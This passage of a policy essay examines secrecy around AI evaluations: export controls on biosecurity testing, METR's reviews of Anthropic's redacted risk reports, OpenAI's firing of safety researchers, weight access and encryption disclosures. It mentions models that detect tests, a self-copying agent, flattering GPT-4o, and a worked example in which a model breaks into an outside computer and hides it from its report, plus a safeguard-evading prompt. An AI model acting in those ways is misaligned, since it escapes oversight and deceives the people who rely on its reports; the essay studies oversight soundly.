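Both sets of rules treat showing the transcript to a foreign colleague in the same American office as an export. The Commerce Department often doesn't require a licence if the colleague comes from one of the 43 members of the Australia Group, which tries to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Canada and Britain belong to it, but Singapore doesn't. The State Department has exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but they exclude controlled information about biological agents. A chat with a British colleague about how a model could help weaponise anthrax might therefore need the State Department's permission.

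Companies try to finish these tests in weeks, so waiting a month for a licence is a serious problem. One round of testing might also need several licences, from two agencies, for different people. A company can delay its model, risk breaking the law, or use only American testers, which would exclude many of the best experts. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a paper in *Science* in which researchers working in the United States, Switzerland and Britain exposed ways to use AI to evade the screening of DNA orders, and helped to fix the weaknesses.

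Both departments can approve repeated transfers to named foreign partners for several years, so a large company with a stable team could avoid much of the delay by planning ahead. This helps less when a company needs a new specialist at short notice. The Commerce Department also has an exception for foreign government agencies that work with the United States or its allies on biodefence. Britain's AI Security Institute might qualify, but a private testing company wouldn't.

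Another rule forbids Americans to do anything they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons anywhere in the world. A tester who gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen might worry about breaking this rule. Bloomfield and colleagues think an honest safety test isn't assistance. They are surely right, but a researcher who could go to prison would want the government to confirm this.

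#### OpenAI's request

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked the White House science office in October 2025 to remove these obstacles (Lehane, 2025). He wanted the two departments to issue general authorisations for safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, or to confirm that companies didn't need them. Vetted staff could then run tests without waiting for individual licences. Unless the departments agree, the ordinary rules apply.

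The same letter asked the government for a Freedom of Information Act exemption covering sensitive technical data that companies voluntarily share with CAISI. The first request would let more experts see test results, while this exemption would make it harder for the public to see them.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose clear guidance, faster decisions and a narrow exception for approved organisations. These organisations would have to screen their staff and keep records for the government to inspect, and could share material only with people from low-risk countries. This seems better than a blanket exemption, because some of these transcripts are dangerous.

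#### Does export law discourage testing?

Nobody has shown that these rules have stopped a particular test. Bloomfield and colleagues explain why a company might test less, but they don't name one that did. OpenAI's letter shows that a major developer considers the rules a burden, but most companies would like fewer rules, and the letter doesn't say how long OpenAI waited for licences or name any tests it dropped.

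Bloomfield and colleagues also point out that export law gives companies a reason to test their models. If a public model gives controlled biological information to a foreign user, the developer could be responsible for an illegal export. Civil liability is strict, so a developer can't escape it by not knowing what its model can do.

Criminal liability, by contrast, may discourage a cynical company from looking closely for problems. It requires a wilful violation, and a company that found a problem before release would struggle to argue that it broke the law by accident. An exception for testing would at least make the test itself legally safe to run, while leaving the company responsible for what it releases.

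A broad export order could interrupt far more safety work than these biological rules do. The June 2026 order against Anthropic covered the company's own foreign staff for two weeks. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that such a ban bars most of an American laboratory's engineers from its best models, because up to 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born. They probably overestimate the number barred, since many foreign-born engineers are American citizens or permanent residents, whom the deemed-export rule doesn't cover. But losing even a tenth of the people who build a model's safeguards would harm safety work.

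### What METR saw at Anthropic

Since CAISI reportedly stopped publishing reports on leading American models, the public has depended more on private reviewers such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and examines companies' claims about risk. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company gives outside evaluators deep access and lets them report their conclusions.

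Four of METR's reviews from 2026 show how this works in practice.

| Published | Subject | What METR saw | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Risks from automated research, in Anthropic's February report | The report and some non-public material | Much of the evidence behind the report |
| October | Risks from misaligned models, in the August report | The internal version of the report | Some examples in the internal version |
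| November | Risks from automated research, in the August report | The private report and extensive internal data | Parts of the private report |
| November | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In the May review, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied partly on its own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. The report used a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of the evidence, including the survey itself, wasn't public. A reader with only Anthropic's summary of the survey would have had little chance of noticing the miscounted answer.

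*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because the safeguards were good. Examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

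Anthropic's public and private accounts of the speed of its research differed similarly. In August it told the public that AI was making this research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

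In both cases from August, the private version was less reassuring than the public one, so someone who read only the public report would have been somewhat too optimistic. Two cases don't prove that Anthropic hides bad news, and it did let METR read the private versions.

### How much can the public check?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the hardest of the four to check. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week investigation that used performance data on released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys. METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance caused about 80%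 of the current acceleration.

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Their agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on them. A table in the report also lists the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. This arrangement is valuable because readers at least know roughly what is missing.

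Public readers can partly check whether progress has doubled. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue for one big jump and no general acceleration. METR's figures for internal models make that argument much harder to defend.

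It is much harder to check why progress sped up and whether the trend will continue. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. This is unfortunate because a government deciding whether to slow AI development needs information about the coming year more than about the past one.

#### Whose secrecy was it?

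Anthropic chose these redactions itself. It told METR that they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and it didn't cite classification or export control. If a government agency had classified the same evidence, METR's staff would have needed security clearances to read it, and the law might have stopped them from even describing what they left out.

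Anthropic's reason for the redactions is at least partly about safety. If rapid, AI-driven progress is dangerous, then publishing a guide to achieving it is dangerous too. But a company that cared only about its profits would make the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much safety influenced the decision.

A British parliamentary committee has tried to obtain the full version of METR's report on Anthropic. On December 4, 2026, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf to provide it. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this "a trade-off". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 and arguing that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies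 put competition before public safety.

Byrne's request seems reasonable. Anthropic's argument is about competitors, who wouldn't see a confidential copy unless somebody leaked it. The committee would need an expert adviser to make much use of the evidence, but that doesn't justify refusing the document.

#### Is a trusted reviewer enough?

Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. Accepting them was fair for a single investigation, since METR couldn't have seen the data without Anthropic's consent. He also supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company.

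This arrangement may be less satisfactory in the long run. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only show that a model has learned to pass them.

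This argument is convincing. An accountant can keep a client's records private because accountants broadly agree on how to calculate a profit. METR had no comparable standard for deciding how much of Anthropic's progress came from AI, so other researchers need to see its reasoning and argue with it. If they can't, the next reviewer could repeat an honest mistake that METR made.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

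Outside reviewers also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

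The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company needs some rules, because a careless employee could expose its techniques or an unfixed security flaw. The dismissals show that a safety researcher can be fired for breaking those rules or appearing to. They don't show that other employees have stopped talking to evaluators, though some have probably become more cautious. Companies could reduce the problem by writing down what staff may tell an approved evaluator.

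### Which research needs the weights?

Many safety researchers never need a copy of the weights, but some important experiments require either the weights or special help from the developer.

| Question | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|
| How often does the model refuse dangerous requests or cheat on tasks? | An ordinary account |
| What can the model do without its safeguards? | The weights, or a special version from the developer |
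| How easily can further training remove the safeguards? | The weights, or a service for fine-tuning the model |
| Does the model recognise a test without mentioning it? | The weights, or tools for reading its internal activity on the developer's servers |
| Is AI speeding up the company's own research? | Internal records and interviews |

A researcher with only a user account can see just what a model writes. With the weights, the researcher can also record the model's internal activity while it answers, change part of that activity, and see whether the answer changes. This can help show whether a model behaves well only because it has detected a test.

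A developer can keep the weights on its own servers, let outside researchers run experiments there, and limit what they can take out. This is much safer than giving every university a copy, and it should be enough for most work on closed models. The main drawback is that the developer decides who gets access, and it may not invite its harshest critics.

If the US government put model weights back on its export control list, a foreign scientist at an American laboratory could need a licence to work with them, even to make a model safer.

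#### What happens to replication?

Other scientists can repeat an experiment on an open-weight model years later, using the same file. For example, when a Fudan University team reported that an agent running on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B could copy itself, any well-equipped laboratory could download the model and run the test.

An experiment on a closed model is harder to repeat because the developer can change or withdraw the model. After OpenAI undid the 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, outsiders could no longer test that version. Any researcher studying Fable 5 on June 12, 2026 would have had to stop for almost three weeks because of the export order. If a developer never releases a model, other scientists have to trust the people who tested it.

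Open-weight models are a partial substitute for closed ones. They trail the best closed models by only a few months, so a researcher can use one to develop a method for detecting deception and then ask a company to try it on a stronger model. But what the researcher finds about an open model may not be true of a closed one. Evidence that Qwen deceives its users doesn't show that Claude does, because different companies trained them in different ways.

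Restrictions on publishing weights would harm safety research as well as business. University researchers would probably suffer most, because they can't train a frontier model themselves and may not have a developer's permission to study one. This is still a prediction, since both American and Chinese companies were publishing strong models in late 2026. If they stopped, researchers would gradually learn less about the models people use by studying the open ones that remained.

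## Which information should be protected, for how long and by whom?

Most results from testing an AI model are safe to publish, usually by the time the model goes on sale. A small part, mainly unfixed software flaws and working attacks, should be kept strictly secret, usually only until defenders have acted. Few people want to hide or publish everything. The disagreement is mostly about who has to justify the choice in doubtful cases, and whether the government can judge its own secrets fairly.

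### The main positions

#### Broad protection

Supporters of broad protection think officials should keep information secret in doubtful cases, because they can publish it later but can't take it back once it is published. An evaluation result can help a spy even if it contains no instructions, because knowing that something is possible is often a large part of discovering it. For example, if a foreign agency learns that an American model has found a weakness in a common encryption method, it can put its own mathematicians to work on that method.

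The case for protecting a closed model's weights is simpler, because the public would learn almost nothing from looking at them, while anyone who stole them would have the whole model.

Even critics of official secrecy see a reason for some of it. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) explains that keeping a cyber benchmark secret stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal American companies' research on breaking encryption. It also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime, but approves of it as "smart, proactive thinking".

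On December 8, 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested that governments and national laboratories might keep some dangerous capabilities for themselves, including the ability to break encryption.

Broad protection works only if officials warn everyone who needs to act and keep the information from everyone else. That is hard when those who need to act include thousands of hospitals and water companies.

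#### Openness by default

Most defenders, including hospital technicians and the volunteers who maintain free software, don't have security clearances. They can't prepare for a danger that officials hide from them, and nobody outside can correct a mistake that officials make in a secret test.

Hickok applies this argument to the June executive order, which doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give the GAO a role. Drug approval and vehicle safety, by contrast, both involve published criteria and records that outsiders can eventually review. Hickok goes too far in adding that nobody can get information through freedom-of-information requests, since the lawsuit over the White House framework has produced some records, though heavily redacted.

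Secrecy can also protect large companies from competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition from the left and right that wants the White House framework published. Officials had previewed it to big companies but largely left out open-source developers. Truth on the Market's *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* argues more broadly that AI policy often confuses national security with protecting incumbents. It compares AI to malware rather than uranium, because people can adapt AI easily and governments can't contain it for long. It recommends that officials focus instead on strengthening the systems that attackers target.

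These are good reasons to publish scores, thresholds and rules, but not to publish a working attack on a hospital's software before the flaw is fixed, which hardly anyone argues for.

#### Selective protection

Others, including the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, would sort the information by what it enables. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) welcomes closer coordination with national security agencies over discoveries that threaten systems in use, but distinguishes caution about disclosure from slowing down research. The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) takes a similar position on official tests. Rosen and O'Brien also support classified benchmarks, but want them balanced with transparency and congressional oversight.

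Selective protection is the most sensible of the three, but it depends heavily on who decides what to protect. Officials may lose their careers for releasing something harmful but usually face no consequences for withholding something harmless, so without deadlines and outside checks, selective protection will tend to become broad protection.

### What earlier disputes teach

#### Software flaws

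Security researchers have argued for decades about publishing software flaws, and most have settled on coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, waits for a fix, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker meets the deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. In 2025 it also began announcing its reports within about a week of making them, naming the product and the deadline but giving no technical details.

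This system works because the secrecy ends on a date that the maker can't keep postponing. Before such deadlines were common, some companies ignored reports.

Governments have a worse record when they keep flaws for their own use. The NSA reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling the company. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's stolen attack tool a month later. In May, the WannaCry attack used the tool to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals that hadn't installed the fix.

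The comparison with AI works well for the flaws a model finds, but much less well for the model's ability to find them. A company can fix a flaw in a browser, but no patch will make everyone's software safe from a model that is good at hacking. A 90-day deadline is also harder to meet when there are many flaws. A volunteer who maintains a free program can't repair hundreds in that time, so the finder may have to rank them and help write the fixes.

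#### Bird flu

The Dutch licence dispute over Ron Fouchier's paper was part of a wider argument about bird flu research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's laboratory in Wisconsin, like Fouchier's, had made the H5N1 virus spread through the air between ferrets. In December 2011, an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the two teams publish their conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Flu researchers then paused this kind of experiment for about a year.

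The board changed its mind in March 2012, voting unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's main findings. Both papers were published by the end of June. The revised papers showed that the altered viruses were less deadly to the ferrets than many people had feared, and health agencies wanted to watch for the same mutations in wild birds. The government also had no workable way to give the missing details only to the scientists who needed them.

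That last problem matters most for AI. Redacting part of a report is easy, but it can hurt defenders if nobody has arranged how they will get the full version. Governments should decide who qualifies to receive it and how to reach them before an alarming result arrives. The bird flu board also intervened late, after the experiments were finished and the papers had been submitted to journals.

Published virus research and published software attacks differ in how quickly people can use them. Making a dangerous virus takes skill, equipment and time, even with a published method. Someone who copies a working software attack can run it the same day, which justifies more secrecy at first. But the software flaw may be fixed within a few months, while a dangerous mutation stays dangerous.

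#### Cryptography

In late 2026, AI companies found two sets of results about encryption, and handled them in almost opposite ways.

| | Lattice results | Discoveries about encryption in current use |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What the companies published | The full results | A short statement that weaknesses exist |
| Who assessed them | Outside experts, then anyone | Governments, out of public view |
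| Official advice | Keep using the new standards | Switch to the new standards faster |

Anthropic shared its lattice results with outside cryptographers on November 16 and published them on November 30. Lattices are mathematical structures behind several new encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), also published on November 30, explains that the computation needed for the attack grows more slowly than anyone had expected as a number called n increases. The current standards fix n at 256 and gain security in another way, so the discovery doesn't make them practical to break. Breaking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

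The panel could therefore give users precise advice, telling them to keep switching, choose the highest security level they could support, and combine methods based on different mathematics. A day later, Ryan (2026) published *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a guide for people who run the affected systems. Within about two days, a frightening headline about AI breaking encryption had become a manageable technical problem.

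The other discoveries caused much more confusion. On December 2, US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption now in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that it wasn't clear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice work. The next day, a British official clarified that the discovery was new, valid and about other algorithms, but wouldn't name them (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Britain had learned of it through classified channels.

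Anthropic and OpenAI then acknowledged the discoveries in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, and that they would keep their methods and exact timelines private. Both now plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

Withholding the attack itself was probably right. Nobody can patch a mathematical weakness, so users have to replace the encryption, and the best advice is the same whichever old method is weak. But because of the secrecy, a bank with a limited budget can't tell which of its old systems to replace first.

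It is less clear how long the secret can last. IBM researchers had discovered a powerful attack on ciphers by 1974 and kept it secret after consulting the NSA. Academics didn't publish it until around 1990. IBM had already strengthened its own cipher against it, but some designers who didn't know about the attack built ciphers that were easy to break. A secret like that is unlikely to last 16 years now, since two companies found the new weaknesses separately within months.

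#### Should the government restrict the research too?

Some officials reportedly also want to control future discoveries. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* describes possible rules that would require clearances for sensitive cryptography research and limit what commercial AI users can do. The NSA might also get advance access to important findings, according to *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026). VandeHei reports that the administration has already asked companies to pause such work, though it's unclear whether all of them did. The NSA denies that it is trying to slow AI down (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

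Castro's best evidence against such rules comes from the history of encryption. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which the government would hold spare keys. An outside researcher, Matt Blaze, found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually abandoned the plan. The NSA's influence later weakened an official standard for generating encryption keys, which damaged trust in American standards. The agency has to both protect American communications and read foreign ones, so it shouldn't be the only judge of which weaknesses people may study.

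Companies have started to restrict this research themselves. Grubbs (2026) reports in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that Anthropic now bars customers from using its models to develop new ways of breaking widely used encryption. Anthropic expects this to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but accepts that the rule may block legitimate work, including some number theory. Because very few users are cryptographers, the rule could still affect a large share of their sessions.

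Grubbs, a cryptographer, fears that big companies will negotiate exceptions while universities and startups can't. He also warns that the limits could block engineers trying to fix the weaknesses that caused the current alarm. Vetted access for academics would be much better than a ban on everyone. Goldwasser's distinction is useful here because a government can ask someone to delay publishing an attack without stopping others from looking for it.

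### A worked example

Suppose a company tests an unreleased closed model on 50 widely used programs. The model finds 30 serious flaws that nobody knew about and writes working attacks for eight of them. In two runs it also breaks into a computer outside the test and leaves this out of its report. Later, an outside tester finds a prompt that gets around the model's safeguards.

The main result is that the model can find serious flaws in common software without human help. Attackers would learn that such a model is worth stealing, but they probably assume this already. Hospitals could use the warning to justify updating their software sooner, and the public could judge whether the release was responsible. The company should publish the result no later than it releases the model.

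**The method** includes the number of attempts, the tools the model had and whether the safeguards were on. The company should publish it too, because it gives attackers little help and stops readers from misunderstanding the result. The exception is the names of the 50 programs, which the company should withhold until the flaws are fixed. Naming a product was fairly safe when finding its flaws took an expert weeks, but it is riskier now that an attacker can use a model to look for them.

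**The techniques for getting the best performance** are harder to judge. If special prompts and tools raised the number of flaws found from 10 to 30, both attackers and defenders could use them with an open-weight model. The company should share these techniques with other testers at first, then publish them once similar ones are widely available.

**Test questions** help attackers only if they reveal flaws that haven't been fixed. Testers should still keep the questions private while the test is in use, and publish old ones when they replace them.

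**The flaws and working attacks** are the most dangerous part of this record. An attacker could use them at once, but the makers of the affected products can't fix flaws they don't know about. The company should tell each maker immediately and publish a description of the flaw after the fix, or after about 90 days if the maker does nothing. It has little reason to publish the eight working attacks at all.

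**The prompt that gets around the safeguards** would let ordinary customers use the model for hacking. The company needs the exact wording, and its competitors should test it on their own models. Everyone else can wait to see the prompt until the company has fixed the problem.

Knowing about the hidden break-in would give an attacker almost no help. Customers who let the model work on their networks badly need to know about it so they can limit what the model can reach. Publishing it would embarrass the company more than anything else in the record, which is a good reason not to leave the decision entirely to the company.

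The same record would meet different rules depending on where the company works:

| Part of the record | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result and method | The company may publish; California requires a risk summary from large developers | Usually free to publish, unless officials classify it | The company may publish; the full results go to the AI Office |
| Techniques | Trade secret; some hacking technology may need an export licence | The draft catalogue would restrict exports of AI technology for finding flaws | Trade secret; a licence for technology specific to intrusion software |
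| Test questions | Trade secret | Trade secret, or a state secret if officials classify them | Trade secret; regulators must keep their copies confidential |
| Flaws and attacks | Intrusion-software controls exempt reporting a flaw to get it fixed | Details may go abroad only to the product's maker | Similar exemption for reporting |
| Way around the safeguards | Usually the company's choice | Possibly covered by the rules on software flaws | Part of the report to the AI Office |
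| Hidden break-in | The company may publish; if it affects catastrophic risk, the California summary should reflect it | Usually free to publish | Part of the report to the AI Office |

If the NSA had run the test, it could classify its own record of the test but not the company's. The EU's AI Office would learn about the break-in, but the public might not.

None of the three systems clearly requires a company to publish a finding that its model broke out of a test or hid what it had done, although customers need that finding most. The law should require prompt public notice of such behavior, even if the technical details stay private.

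### Would the proposed safeguards work?

#### Unclassified summaries

A summary can warn people without helping attackers, but it must include enough detail for people to act on. The December 2 warning left readers unsure which research it was about. A sentence stating that the problem was separate from Anthropic's lattice work would have prevented much of the confusion. British officials disclosed this a day later with no obvious harm.

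A useful summary of the example above would include what kind of software the model attacked, whether the model's safeguards were on, and what defenders should do. Someone outside the agency that ran the test should confirm that the summary is fair, because officials can easily exaggerate a weak result or play down a serious one.

#### Expiry dates

The general classification order already requires American officials to set a date or event when secrecy ends. If they can't choose an earlier one, the default is 10 years, and they can extend it to 25 for sensitive material. That is far too long for most AI test results, since open-weight models often match the best closed ones within months. Without a new law, officials could instead set a six-month limit on a capability score, or end its secrecy when an open-weight model reaches the same level.

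Other information should be protected for different lengths of time. Secrecy about a flaw should usually end after the flaw is fixed, and secrecy about test questions should end when the testers retire them. The encryption discoveries are the hardest case because foreign agencies are already storing encrypted messages to read later. Officials have a good reason to keep the attack secret while people switch to new encryption. But they should review that decision every few months in case somebody else has found the attack, because a weakness that a rival already knows about is dangerous mainly to people who haven't heard of it.

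#### Cleared outside reviewers

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director helps set the secret threshold for covered models and also decides which models meet it. If the agency makes a technical mistake, no qualified outsider can catch it. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the proposal, wants the Defense Department to bring in research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and don't depend on AI companies for money. Officials would still make the final decision.

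This idea is practical because the centres could probably start fairly soon. But they depend on government money, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. They would be good at catching technical errors but less good at telling their sponsor that it has kept too much secret. The reviewers should therefore include some people whose careers don't depend on defence contracts.

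Rosen and O'Brien also want a reserve of experts who already have clearances and can help in an emergency. This would save months, though it would exclude many foreign specialists. For a company's private findings, an uncleared panel may work just as well, since the lattice experts did their job in two weeks.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group asks AI companies to share what they tried, how much effort they spent and which systems resisted attack. This is an especially good suggestion because the results of failed attacks help defenders choose replacements, while attackers mostly learn from them where not to look.

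#### Reports to legislatures

Members of the congressional intelligence committees can already read classified material, so security is a poor excuse for not briefing them on model evaluations. The administration could tell them how many models it has tested, delayed or rejected, and why. It could also publish the numbers without identifying the models. If, as VandeHei reports, officials have rejected several models, Congress should at least know how often this happens.

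Few legislators can judge a cyber benchmark themselves, but the GAO could check whether officials apply their threshold consistently, which would address one of Hickok's complaints. The European Parliament already has arrangements for reading classified documents and could make similar checks. Legislative oversight would achieve little in China, because the legislature rarely challenges the ministries or the Communist Party.

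#### A route of appeal

An appeal is useful only if it is decided before the technology has changed. The existing American panel is far too slow, so AI results would need a separate process with a short deadline, perhaps 30 days. Both researchers and the developer should be able to appeal, because the developer may be happy for a bad result to stay secret.

People who are refused access also need to know which requirement officials think they failed to meet. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria, based on what each organisation does, for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models. A water company that officials turned down could then use those criteria to explain why it qualifies.

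All of these safeguards apply only to formal decisions, but the reported pause in encryption research was a request. A company that agrees to a request has nothing to appeal, and a professor whose AI model suddenly refuses to help with a proof may never learn whether the government was involved. Officials should have to put such requests in writing, give a reason and an end date, and send a copy to Congress.
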